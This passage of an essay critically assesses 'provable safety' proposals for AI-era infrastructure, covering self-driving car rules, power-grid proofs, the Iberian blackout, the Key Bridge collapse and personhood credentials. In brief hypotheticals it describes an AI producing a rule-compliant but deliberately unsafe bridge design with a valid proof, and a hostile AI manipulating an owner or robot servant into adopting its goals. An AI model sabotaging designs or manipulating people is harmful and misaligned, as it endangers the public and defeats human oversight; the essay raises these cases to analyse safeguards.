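Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover illustrates the risk from vehicle parts that such proofs leave out. He cites an estimate that software accounts for only 20% of the risk. If a mission had a 10% chance of failing, flawless software would reduce that to about 8%. But the rover didn't face deliberate attacks, which can make a software fault more damaging than a parachute failure that affects a single vehicle. An attacker who finds a fault in one delivery drone can use it against every drone of that model. The 20% figure therefore probably understates how much verified software would help against the attackers Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

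### Driving without being to blame

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to set minimum requirements for every self-driving car. Mobileye says in a fact sheet that the model turns "human notions of safe driving" into formulas. A car that obeys these formulas should never cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one that someone else causes.

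David Manheim, who works on AI risk, centres *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) on RSS. The paper answers critics who doubt that proofs are useful in the physical world, and it proposes a safety argument built in layers. The lowest layer is a verified operating-system kernel like seL4. Ordinary engineering analysis then gives the sensors' failure rate. A small proven program sits between the driving neural network and the car's controls, and blocks any command that breaks the RSS rules. The argument would then show that the car causes accidents only when its sensors are wrong, which happens at a known low rate.

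A commenter called this a "total misrepresentation" of RSS. The car may overestimate its brakes on a slippery road, or misread the road layout even though its sensors work. The commenter also complained that the RSS paper assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, which real pedestrians don't.

Manheim replied that slippery roads belong to the ordinary engineering analysis and that the paper does deal with pedestrians. On a residential street, it requires the car to keep enough distance that, even if it accelerates for its full reaction time before braking, it stays at least 50 centimetres from the pedestrian. This is nearly the same calculation as for the warehouse robot. If a car at 30 km/h reacts in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s², it has to be about 12.2 metres from the pedestrian.

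Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is difficult to apply when a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead of the car. Whether the car is to blame depends on whether it should have expected a child there and slowed down. Slides on RSS published by NIST explain that this depends on the road. In a neighbourhood without sidewalks, people are likely to be walking or playing in the street, whereas sidewalks keep people away from traffic and let cars drive faster. A sensible driver reasons the same way, but this makes the rule depend on a judgment about where to expect children, and a car on a street with sidewalks may hit the child without breaking the rule.

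For such emergencies, Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* has a further rule that requires the car to swerve into the next lane, even if that breaks a traffic rule, provided this doesn't cause another collision. Manheim considers this the hardest of the rules to enforce and points out that the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally need it. He is right about the guarantee, but few people would call a car safe if it could brake straight ahead, hit a child it could have swerved around, and still be blameless.

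Another commenter doubted that fault is defined precisely enough for a proof. If a car skids on oil, the cause may be a saboteur or an overturned lorry, and if it skids on ice, perhaps the city should have salted the road. The commenter also quoted a company document that hopes RSS will protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability", and noted that this gives Mobileye a reason to make the model look more complete than it is.

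Manheim edited the post in response. He had written that cars obeying the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were incorrect. He changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked this and added the phrase to his title.

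Dietterich also thought perception was a harder problem than the post allowed. A car has to recognize when it is looking at something unlike anything in its training data, and he believed no method could guarantee this. If the sensors miss one pedestrian in a million, a fleet that passes ten million pedestrians a day will miss about ten of them, even if its driving rules have been proved safe. That rate is an average over ordinary pedestrians, so it is a poor guide to how often the sensors would miss someone who deliberately wears a pattern that confuses cameras.

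The gate itself may be impractical. A third critic expected it either to restrict the car too much for it to drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that most of the rules are simple, since a gate can enforce following distances largely by limiting speed, and a short formula covers lane changes. That seems plausible for a motorway. He admits that this part of the plan still has unsolved problems.

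Omohundro welcomed the post. In a comment under it, he wrote that if people can choose "precise coarse safety criteria", a formal gatekeeper between the AI and the motors can enforce them. That is a much more modest aim than proving that a journey is safe. He went further in his replies to Dickson, where he listed how autonomous vehicles should navigate cities among his "magical" tasks, along with recognizing harmful DNA. But he disagreed with Manheim's reliance on the courts to deter people from sabotaging cars, objecting that punishment after the fact is of little use if nobody can tell who released a harmful AI system.

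A further comment lists ten crimes that someone could commit by taking control of self-driving cars, including murder for hire, blocking roads for ransom and delivering explosives. RSS would help prevent the murders, since it forbids the car to hit people. It would not prevent the delivery of explosives, because a car carrying them can still keep a safe following distance. Manheim thinks vehicle safety is the wrong way to protect against terrorists, and he doesn't want a car that refuses to start because it suspects its passenger of theft. His position is reasonable for cars, but it is a problem for the bioterrorism scenario, which depends on the drone's own control system to stop the attack.

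Companies that run driverless cars argue that they are safe mainly with statistics. Waymo publishes its crash rates per mile beside estimates for human drivers. Such figures cover every condition the cars met, including wet roads and pedestrians behaving unexpectedly, without anyone having to model them. But they are slow to collect for rare events. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The figures also come from a period when few people were attacking the cars, so they are weakest as evidence of safety against deliberate attacks, which is the case for which Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs.

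### Models that allow more than can happen

The warehouse proof relies on over-approximation, since it treats people as points that can turn instantly in any direction. This method can go wrong by including results that are impossible. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. But simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated numbers, so it calculates 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and gets the interval [−1, 1].

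That result is sound, because the true answer lies inside the interval, but it may be useless. If safety requires the answer to be below 0.5, the proof fails even though the system is safe. The excess width can also grow. A controller might halve a steering error at every step by computing x − x/2. An error that starts between 0 and 1 is below 0.001 after ten steps, but interval arithmetic makes the range one and a half times as wide at each step, so it is about 58 units wide by the end. Writing the formula as x/2 removes the problem.

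Mitsch and colleagues' first rule for keeping a robot clear of obstacles was too cautious for a robot driving in a tight circle. A robot moving at 4 units per second around a circle with a circumference of 2 goes round twice in one second. The rule required a gap of 4, the distance along the path, although the robot never gets more than 2/π, or about 0.64, from where it started. They then proved a second rule that measures the obstacle's distance from the circle. An over-approximation that is too cautious can often be improved, but each improvement needs a new idea and a new proof.

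Ammann uses over-approximation to answer people who say that no world model could be good enough. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that limit may be all the safety specification requires. Where even the probabilities are unknown, the model can leave them unspecified. She also points to Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and adding three springs to the simulation made it good enough for the robot to beat most people.

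The springs are a simple model that works for a table-tennis robot, where occasional errors are acceptable. They are a poor example of a sound model because, as Ammann says herself, nobody has certified a limit on their error.

A better argument for provable safety uses what engineers call a simplex architecture, in which a capable but untrusted controller runs the machine and a simple backup controller stands ready. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still take over and return the machine to safety. It doesn't have to show that the capable controller will be safe forever. The stopping-distance rule has the same structure, with the brakes as the backup, and works well because a stopped robot can stay stopped. But a lorry that stops on a motorway can be hit from behind, and a drone that stops in mid-air is still draining a limited battery, so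 its backup has to find somewhere to land.

In reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being so broad that they prove nothing useful. He thinks monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when asked whether the method is feasible, and about near-future AI in general when asked why it matters.

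Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, because the stopping-distance theorem is a sound over-approximation that still lets a robot move at a useful speed. His point about monitoring is also a little unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model still fits. His complaint about shifting between settings is better founded. Ammann says the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, but not problems that depend on what individual people do (models of human psychology would be harder still). Yet she also lists autonomous vehicles among its present or near-future uses, even though driving in a city depends on what individual people do.

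The robot from the wet-floor example shows the trade-off between a sound model and a usable one. Suppose it is now on a dry, crowded pavement with people one metre away. If the model assumes that nobody exceeds 1.5 m/s, a walking pace, the robot may travel at about 0.7 m/s, which is slow but enough to make its deliveries. However, a single jogger would make that assumption false. A model that allows for sprinters at 10 m/s is almost certainly sound, but the robot may not start until everyone is more than 1.5 metres away, and it needs 12.8 metres of clear space to travel at 2 m/s. On most busy streets, it would be unable to move.

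## Power supplies, ships and bridges

Stopping a power grid causes the blackout people want to prevent, so a grid can't stop whenever nobody has proved its next action safe, as a robot can. Whether one power station's action is safe also depends on what hundreds of others are doing at the same moment.

The advocates give very little detail about power supplies, ships and bridges. Tegmark and Omohundro devote four sentences to critical infrastructure in their 2023 paper. They want it to run on provably compliant hardware and proof-carrying code, with proofs that systems are safe in combination as well as separately. Their one example is the launch code for American nuclear missiles, which they say was eight zeros for 15 years.

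In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro lists power grid controllers among the insecure systems that society should replace, along with train controllers, satellite networks and voting machines. He doubts that anyone will replace them until a disaster forces it, and wants detailed plans ready for when that happens. A commenter thought demonstrations and tutorials would do more good than principles, because most engineers have no idea how to build provably safe systems. Dickson thinks verified code is worth having in power plants, but has doubts about how the code interacts with the physical plant.

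### How fast a grid's frequency falls

A simple calculation, which is not the advocates' own, illustrates what a proof about a grid might establish. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step, and in Europe they keep the voltage alternating 50 times a second. Engineers measure the energy stored in their heavy rotors in seconds, written H. If H = 4 s, the rotors hold enough energy to supply the grid's whole output for four seconds. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power, so the missing energy comes from the remaining rotors, which slow down.

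If P is the total output and f₀ the normal frequency, the rotors store HP(f/f₀)² at frequency f. After the grid loses a share ΔP of its generation, this energy drains at the rate ΔP × P. Near the normal frequency, that means

df/dt = −f₀ΔP/(2H).

With 5% of generation lost and H = 4 s, the frequency falls by 0.3125 Hz a second and reaches 49 Hz in 3.2 seconds. With H = 2 s, it takes 1.6 seconds. European grids start cutting off customers automatically at about 49 Hz. The formula leaves out control systems and the fall in demand as customers' motors slow down.

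Now suppose that reserves start to replace the lost power after d seconds and rise steadily to full strength over the next T seconds. The theorem would then be:

If the grid loses at most a share ΔP and stores at least H seconds of energy, its frequency falls by at most f₀ΔP/(2H) × (d + T/2).

FAU (2025), an early account of the Iberian blackout from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg, says that European rules give reserves 2 seconds to start and up to 30 seconds to deploy fully. With a 2-second delay and H = 4 s, the reserves in the example would have to reach full strength within another 2.4 seconds to keep the frequency above 49 Hz. With H = 2 s, the frequency would fall below 49 Hz before the reserves had to start. The rules are less alarming than this comparison suggests, because the example's 5% loss of generation would, across continental Europe, be much more than any single plant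 produces.

The algebra is easy to prove. With more work, a programmer could also prove that the reserves' control software sends its commands on time. But H changes during the day, because solar panels and most wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and contribute no spinning mass. Someone also has to choose the largest loss that the proof covers. Grid operators usually plan for the failure of any one plant or line (the N-1 criterion). The theorem also assumes that the remaining plants will stay connected.

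### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. An early suspected cause was a shortage of stored rotational energy, but *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, says the grid had more than Europe's grid operators recommend. Red Eléctrica has an interest in saying so, since it decided which plants would run that day. Bialek (2026), in an academic presentation on the blackout, also considers the amount more than adequate.

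The failure was in voltage control. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which presents the findings of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, describes three large losses of generation in quick succession. Plants producing 355 MW around Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected, and 928 MW in several provinces followed within about a second. Together, these losses were about 6% of mainland Spain's generation at 12:30, which the think tank Agora Energiewende puts at 32.4 GW. This is close to the loss in the worked example, but the frequency on the peninsula did not start to collapse until 12:33:19, after the voltage was already out of control.

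Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing any work. When a generator disconnects, the voltage rises, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the voltage rises further. Automatic systems in both countries responded by cutting off customers, the standard remedy for a falling frequency, but ENTSO-E says this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may have raised the voltage further, since lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Those systems would have done the same if they had run proved code on tamper-proof hardware.

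Some wind and solar plants contributed to the blackout by following Spain's rules, which required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Whenever they reduced their output, they also absorbed less reactive power. Bialek calls this a major contributing factor and notes that Portugal, like many other countries, requires such plants to help control the voltage automatically.

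Two of the rules were also poorly matched. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. But according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could legally disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin. A formal check of the rules could have found, without any model of the Spanish grid, that a generator may disconnect at 435 kV while the voltage is still within its permitted range. This is a good argument for the advocates, who ask for this kind of proof about systems in combination.

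Other plants broke the rules. Red Eléctrica blames those that didn't absorb enough reactive power, and says its calculations for the day assumed, as always, that every plant would comply. The expert panel found that some conventional generators failed to match their reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, as required. But the requirement did not say how quickly they had to respond to a change in voltage, and missing the target had no economic consequence. The panel also found that many of the settings that disconnect generators automatically differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

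Provable contracts could have prevented the illegal settings, because a controller with such a contract would not run with them. The contracts would not have prevented the settings that were legal but dangerous.

The grid operator had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but its staff connected them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Earlier that day the power flows had oscillated and the voltage had dropped, so staff had disconnected reactors to raise it. The measures that stopped the oscillations also raised the voltage. Those measures would have passed a proof that covered only oscillations, since they worked as intended.

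ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind and says engineers could already deploy the remedies. Engineers had long known that high voltage makes generators disconnect, so a model that included voltage might have revealed the danger in advance. But the modelers would have had to choose to include it, and the operators' own emergency plans dealt mainly with frequency.

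A proof about a working grid would also need good, current data before any blackout happened. In the autumn of 2025, Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that the experts had struggled to get usable records from several Spanish companies and that some were still missing.

The causes that ENTSO-E lists do not include an attack, but an attacker could learn from them. Some plants can change their output so fast that the effect on voltage is like switching a large piece of equipment on or off. Someone who had taken over many of these plants could cause such changes deliberately, using only permitted commands. A contract could prevent this by limiting how fast each plant changes its output, but only if its writers had thought to include that limit. Checking the operator's signature would not stop an attacker who had stolen the operator's key.

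### A bridge that obeys every rule

Bridges are Omohundro's favourite evidence that proofs can establish something useful about the physical world. Dickson had written that people could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Omohundro answered that the world has about five million bridges, that many have stood for hundreds of years, and that collapses are rare enough to make the news. He credits this record to engineers' precise design rules and their knowledge of when the rules apply.

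He proposes to write these rules in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. An AI system that designs a bridge would then have to supply a proof that the design follows them. In a much simplified form, the theorem might be:

For every beam and every combination of loads in the design code, the calculated stress is at most 200 megapascals.

With a safety factor of 1.75, that limit would suit steel that starts to bend permanently at 350 megapascals. Anyone could check the proof, so the city paying for the bridge would not have to rely on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. Omohundro thinks this change in who has to trust whom is one of the main benefits, though he says he hasn't yet found a good way to explain it.

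He also wants proofs about the calculations themselves. Engineers usually compute stresses approximately and then judge whether the results look reasonable, which he blames for failures and deaths. He prefers the European tradition of computing with intervals that provably contain the true answer. The Sleipner A oil platform supports his argument. Its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991 after a computer analysis had underestimated some of the stresses by nearly half. Provable intervals for those stresses would either have shown that the design was unsafe or have been too wide to show that it was safe.

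Another commenter objected that bridge rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. He wrote that if he were in charge of a bridge and secretly wanted it to collapse, he could obey every modern design principle and still bring it down. He would search for a design that followed the rules but was unsafe in ways they didn't cover. An AI system could do the same and still produce a valid proof that its design complied.

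A bridge can fail in a way its designers did not consider, even without a saboteur. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could withstand the steady wind loads its designers had considered, but it collapsed in November 1940, four months after opening, because a moderate wind set the deck twisting and the twisting grew. The rules of the time did not cover that kind of motion.

Omohundro largely accepted the objection. He said he had argued only that formal methods could match present engineering, with the added certainty that designers follow the rules. He agreed that safety against powerful adversaries needs a higher standard, which he would reach by proving that no attack in a specified class can succeed. One way to do this is branch and bound. The prover divides the possible attacks into groups and calculates the worst damage that any attack in each group could do. It discards the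 groups that are provably harmless and splits the others into smaller ones, until it has eliminated them all or found an attack that works.

He applied this to steel in another discussion. Engineers have good models of how a beam bends under load, but an adversary who alters the steel during manufacture can make those models false. He concluded that the formal model must also include ways its assumptions might fail.

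Suppose the altered steel gives way at 180 megapascals. A beam under a stress of 200 will fail, although the proof of compliance is still correct. If the designers allow for steel that weak and keep the same safety factor, they need nearly twice as much of it, and more once they count the added weight. An adversary might weaken the steel further, so they also have to decide how weak a steel to design for. They could instead test the beams when they arrive, which is cheaper but makes the safety of the bridge depend on the tests.

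Omohundro's answer is good, but it changes the theorem being proved. It is feasible to prove that a design follows the code, and doing so would catch careless or dishonest designers. But proving that the bridge will survive a saboteur requires a list of what the saboteur can do, which the existing code does not contain.

### The Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six highway workers died. Omohundro used the accident as an example of poor safety engineering. He asked whether the bridge's designers could have foreseen that a ship might hit a bridge over one of the country's busiest shipping routes. He also asked why the ship's backup generator had not powered its propulsion, and whether attackers could cause the same failure in other ships. He put the cost of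 replacing the bridge at $1.7 billion, but Maryland's leaders now expect it to be about $5 billion, according to CBS News' *Final NTSB report confirms loose wire on ship led to Key Bridge*.

A commenter thought it would be particularly hard to prove that a ship will not lose power for long enough to hit something, because the proof depends on how detailed the model is. A model of the ship in terms of basic physics would be impossibly large. A circuit diagram would make the proof trivial, because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Most engineers would choose a level of detail in between, but a threat to the power supply may not appear at any of those levels. He thought the most anyone could prove was that a modelled power supply withstands a listed set of threats, and he doubted that this would be better than ordinary engineering that put safety ahead of low cost.

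Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent physical failures altogether, but people can prove limits on how likely failures are, build systems that limit the damage, and make failures hard for attackers to trigger. He wondered why the ship had no anchor that dropped automatically when its systems failed, and why no tugboats had escorted it.

The same commenter listed what has to go right for a ship not to hit a bridge. Engineers have to design the ship safely, managers have to approve the design without removing safety features, and the shipyard has to build it as drawn. The crew then has to follow the manuals, and nothing too unusual can happen in the ship's lifetime. All this has to go right for some 60,000 ships. Provably safe design helps with the first step, but he suspected that most failures come later. Omohundro agreed that this is true today. He expects that robots will do much of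 the physical work in future, and that every machine will have a "digital twin", a computer model that engineers keep matched to it. Formal rules could then cover construction and maintenance too.

The United States' National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official report more than a year after this exchange. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) confirms that the trouble began with a loose wire. A misplaced label around its end kept the wire from going fully into its socket. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut off the low-voltage supply, which ran the steering pumps and the pump that cooled the main engine. According to WorkBoat's *NTSB*, the wire had been badly seated since the ship was built about ten years earlier. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) reports that investigators took a month to find it.

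At first, this case seems to clearly support the critic, because the fault arose in construction and no sensible model of a ship's power supply includes the position of the labels.

But the model could have left out labels and allowed any connection to fail at any time for any reason, which is over-approximation applied to wiring. Ten thousand connections give 10,000 single failures and about 50 million pairs, and a computer can check all of them. The single failures would have included this wire, and the analysis would have traced the effects through the breaker and the cooling pump to the main engine. Engineers already do a less exhaustive version of this by hand. The right level of detail is therefore easier to find than the commenter suggested, as long as the aim is to survive a failure rather than predict it.

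The analysis would then have reached the main engine, which shut down automatically when its cooling water pressure dropped. The NTSB found that this arrangement endangered the ship, although it met the classification standards (the technical rules for ships) in force when the ship was built. A proof that the ship complied with those standards would therefore have certified the arrangement. Proving the ship unsafe would have required a stricter rule, such as that no single electrical fault may stop the engine near a bridge. Meeting that rule would cost money, and a large ship with one engine may not be able to do it. The NTSB has asked the Coast Guard to study whether such ships could have backup propulsion and steering.

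The remaining faults were in how the crew ran the ship. The ship had a second transformer that could have restored the low-voltage supply within 10 seconds, but the crew had left the controls on manual, and the first blackout lasted 58 seconds. No regulation or instruction specified which setting to use. The automatic setting would have given the crew more time to recover, though it would not have prevented the blackout.

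The second blackout happened because two diesel generators were getting their fuel from a pump meant for flushing out the pipes during maintenance. The pump had no backup and did not restart by itself when the power came back, so the generators lost fuel pressure and the whole ship lost power. The same thing had happened in port the day before. A proof based on the ship's drawings would have missed the problem, because the drawings show other pumps supplying the generators, and those pumps restart automatically.

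A provable contract might still have caught both problems. The control system could have prevented the ship from leaving port with the breakers on manual or the wrong pump running. This would need sensors on the switches and pumps and a rule written by someone who knew the danger, but hardly any mathematics. It looks quite practical as protection against careless operation, though an ordinary interlock, like the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open, would do much the same. The proof would matter more if somebody were trying to get around the safeguard.

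### The calculation nobody made

The findings about the bridge itself are more favourable to Omohundro. In 1991, and again in 2009, AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, published a method for estimating how likely a ship is to bring down a bridge. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never applied it. The NTSB found that the bridge's risk was almost 30 times AASHTO's threshold, and that the owners of many other bridges probably don't know their bridges' risk either. The authority maintains that the ship was solely at fault, according to CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*. The NTSB attributes the collision to the ship's loss of power, but says that the bridge's lack of protection contributed to the collapse and the deaths.

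A precise rule existed, and someone could have computed the answer from known facts about the bridge and its traffic. Omohundro wants machines to require such calculations and check them, but here even an unproved calculation would have given a strong warning. It would not have needed a model of label positions or the ship's fuel system, because the method assumes that ships sometimes lose control.

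Critics can cite the same facts. AASHTO's method is ordinary engineering statistics and had been available for more than 30 years, but no institution had been willing to apply it to this bridge. The bridge opened in 1977, before the guidance existed, and the ships calling at Baltimore have since become much larger. A proof that the original design met the rules of its day would have been correct but would not have helped. Someone has to keep revising the rules for long-lived structures, and owners have to check old structures against the new versions.

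People prevented some of the harm that night by talking to one another. About a minute after the first blackout, the ship's pilot asked a dispatcher to have the bridge closed. Police officers already there for the roadworks stopped the traffic, and the last vehicles left the bridge about 48 seconds before the collision, but nobody warned the workers. A proved system that limits damage, as Omohundro wants, could well start with an alarm for them.

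### Whether complete physics would help

The argument about levels stems from the same disagreement over fundamental physics that arose over DNA. The theory Omohundro takes from Carroll combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity, and it should hold in any experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts per particle. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts. There is surely deeper physics to discover, but on Carroll's account it can affect ordinary objects only through the theory physicists already have.

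If he is right, an attacker could not defeat a lock or a power supply with some undiscovered force. Omohundro suggests calculating how much time and energy an AI system would need to create conditions in which the theory fails. A commenter noted that cosmic rays above that energy reach the Earth. Omohundro answered that most carry far less, and that an adversary would find it extremely hard to produce the powerful ones. The Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach about 10¹³ electron volts.

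The commenter's main objection, illustrated with ice, was that engineers derive their models from observation and local approximation, not from this theory. Where they have no good model, he said, they add enough margin that the missing effects don't matter. He added that nobody can calculate what the fundamental theory predicts for most everyday objects, so nobody would notice if some of them violated it.

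A physicist in the discussion thought this went too far. He said that each step up from particles to atoms to materials leaves something out, but physicists generally know what it is and why it is safe to ignore. He mentioned that for decades a standard method for calculating the band gap, a property of semiconductors, always gave values that were too small. Everybody in the field knew this and nobody adjusted the results to hide it, which is good evidence of the field's honesty. But a chip designer who needed the right value had to measure it. The physicist said he probably agreed with the commenter about formal verification.

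Omohundro's own account of engineering is close to this. He describes a mechanical design handbook full of equations and tables of lubricant viscosity and the loads that wear out ball bearings, and says the numbers come from both theory and experiment. He also says physicists cannot yet formally justify the step from individual particles to the statistical behaviour of matter. He would add the usual assumptions about this step as axioms and watch for adversaries able to violate them.

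A particular proof therefore still needs measured premises, such as the strength of a batch of steel. Known physics can explain how a label stops a wire from going into its socket, but somebody has to open the switchboard to find out that the label is there.

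## Proof that a speaker is human, and formal rules for voting

The last gate in the bioterrorism scenario is proof of humanness, which is meant to keep the terrorists' bots from manipulating the media. Tegmark and Omohundro don't say what the proof would be about. It can hardly be about the text, since a person and a chatbot can write the same sentence, but a site can check something about the account. One design for this is the personhood credential, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described in *Personhood credentials* (2024).

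### How a personhood credential works

A simplified version has five steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key k, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person opens an account on a site W, the site sends a fresh random number. The phone computes a pseudonym N = H(k, W), where H is a function that nobody can practically reverse.
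4. The phone sends N with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the phone knows a key k that the issuer has signed, and that N = H(k, W). The proof includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
5. The site checks the proof and makes sure that no existing account uses N.

The same key k always produces the same pseudonym N on the same site, so each credential gives its holder one account there. Another site receives a different N, so the two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that the accounts belong to the same person. The issuer can't either, because it never saw k.

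The theorem is that the site opens an account only if whoever asked for it held a key the issuer had signed. As with the biosafety board's signatures, this shows only that an approval is genuine. A program can use a key as well as a person can, so the owner could give the key to a bot, or malware could steal it.

A secure chip could guard the key and require a fingerprint for every post. If its sensor works, it can confirm that a finger touched the phone, but the owner may still have pasted in a chatbot's text. A keyboard that signed every keystroke would not rule this text out, because the owner could retype it by hand. Not all such text is objectionable, either. Someone writing in a second language might ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. People would have to decide whether the result counts as human speech before anyone could write a specification for it.

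Owners can also sell access. In 2023, journalists reported that traders in China were selling credentials from the identity project Worldcoin, which people in poorer countries had obtained by having their eyes scanned. If a credential costs $30, a propagandist pays $300,000 for 10,000 accounts. If the site allows each account 20 posts a day, those accounts can publish 200,000 posts daily. The price would deter a small group but not a government. The credential does make bans more effective, because a banned holder can't simply open another account. Limiting cheap accounts is useful, but the manifesto promised that bots could not manipulate the media at all.

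The issuer can make mistakes too. Suppose its scanner confuses two different people once in a billion comparisons. With 100 million people enrolled, it would wrongly reject nearly 10% of new applicants as duplicates, and they would be unable to post on any site that required the credential. A dishonest issuer could also give credentials to its own bots. The privacy protections would make this hard to detect, because they hide who is behind each account.

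### Credentials in 2025 and 2026

World (formerly Worldcoin), co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. In the spring of 2025, World opened in the United States and reported about 12 million verified people, and the dating app Tinder announced a trial of its credentials in Japan. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The court objected that World had offered people cryptocurrency for their consent and had not properly assessed the risks to their privacy.

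Under a 2024 European Union regulation, member states have until the end of 2026 to offer a related tool, a digital identity wallet that lets people prove a single fact about themselves, such as being over 18. In July 2025, Google released free software for proving a person's age in zero knowledge. A site could use much the same cryptography to check that each person has only one account. But people don't have to use the European wallet, so it doesn't exclude everyone who lacks a proof.

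### A fortune for whoever builds it

One commenter responded to the claim about bots by proposing a business built on a program that decides whether a complex system is provably safe and isn't "simply a rock with the word 'NO' written on it". For the media, the program would have to separate content that provably came from a specific human from everything else, even when adversaries try to fool it. The commenter left the prototype "as an exercise for the reader", but said that the program's owner would have a head start in several industries and that a convincing demonstration alone would attract almost unlimited venture capital.

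Dickson makes a similar argument about drones and DNA synthesizers. He says proofs of their safety would be so valuable that several real examples should come to mind if such proofs were remotely practical.

The argument has some force against a detector of human authorship. Universities, publishers and dating sites would all pay for one, and no product they can buy reliably withstands a determined cheat. But the argument can't show that the task is impossible, particularly if AI is about to make proofs much easier to produce, as Omohundro expects. It also fails against the credential, because investors gave the company behind World $115 million in 2023. The commenter was therefore right about the demand, but World's product checks irises and keys, which is much easier than establishing who wrote a message. A credential is also worth little until many sites accept it, so a company with a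 working design could still fail commercially.

### True statements that mislead

Proof that a human wrote a message doesn't show that the message is honest. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson asks what it would take to prove that a chatbot's reply cannot be used to misinform anyone. The recipient might post the reply on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger on another continent. Whoever builds the world model for the proof doesn't know in advance which of these will happen, so they don't know whose mind to include in it.

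He adds that people may not be able to define misinformation, because a real photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. For example, someone could post a four-year-old picture of a flooded polling station on election day. Some cameras already sign each picture with the date, so anyone who checked would see that the picture was old. But a signature would not reveal that a photographer had pointed the camera at the only empty row in a full hall.

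Whether a statement misleads can also depend on who reads it. Suppose ten volunteers died during a vaccine trial, five in the vaccine group and five in an equally large placebo group. The even split gives no sign that the vaccine killed anyone. A headline reporting ten deaths would be true, but it would alarm readers who knew nothing else about the trial. A checker that examined only the headline could not tell whether its readers knew how the deaths were divided.

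This is a strong argument against any guarantee that an AI system never misleads people, but a much weaker one against proof of humanness, which doesn't assess content. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention owners who want an AGI that "never lies", but that requirement is narrower than Dickson's. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a rule against lying might compare what the system says with what it has recorded as true, and the headline about ten deaths would pass that check.

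### Property that an AI can talk its owner out of

Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, raised a related difficulty long before the manifesto. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he answered Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract". Szabo had argued that the only useful questions about advanced AI concern computer security, particularly the security of property rights.

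Dai once held a similar view, and started Crypto++ partly to help protect people from future superintelligences. He changed his mind because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography, and because he could not define "secure" without referring to somebody's goals.

He imagines living in an impregnable fortress when a hostile AI presents him with a wrong but extremely convincing philosophical argument, and he replaces his goals with the AI's. The walls are intact and nobody has stolen anything, but he asks whether he has really kept his property. The AI might also do this to his robot servant, which would begin to serve the AI while thinking it still served him.

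A programmer could prove that a land registry transfers a house only after the owner's key has signed the transfer. If an AI persuades the owner to sign, the theorem remains true and the owner loses the house. The registry could require a second signature two weeks later, which is easy to formalize and would protect people who had signed under pressure, but not those who still found the AI's argument convincing. A rule that blocked those transfers while allowing ordinary sales would have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

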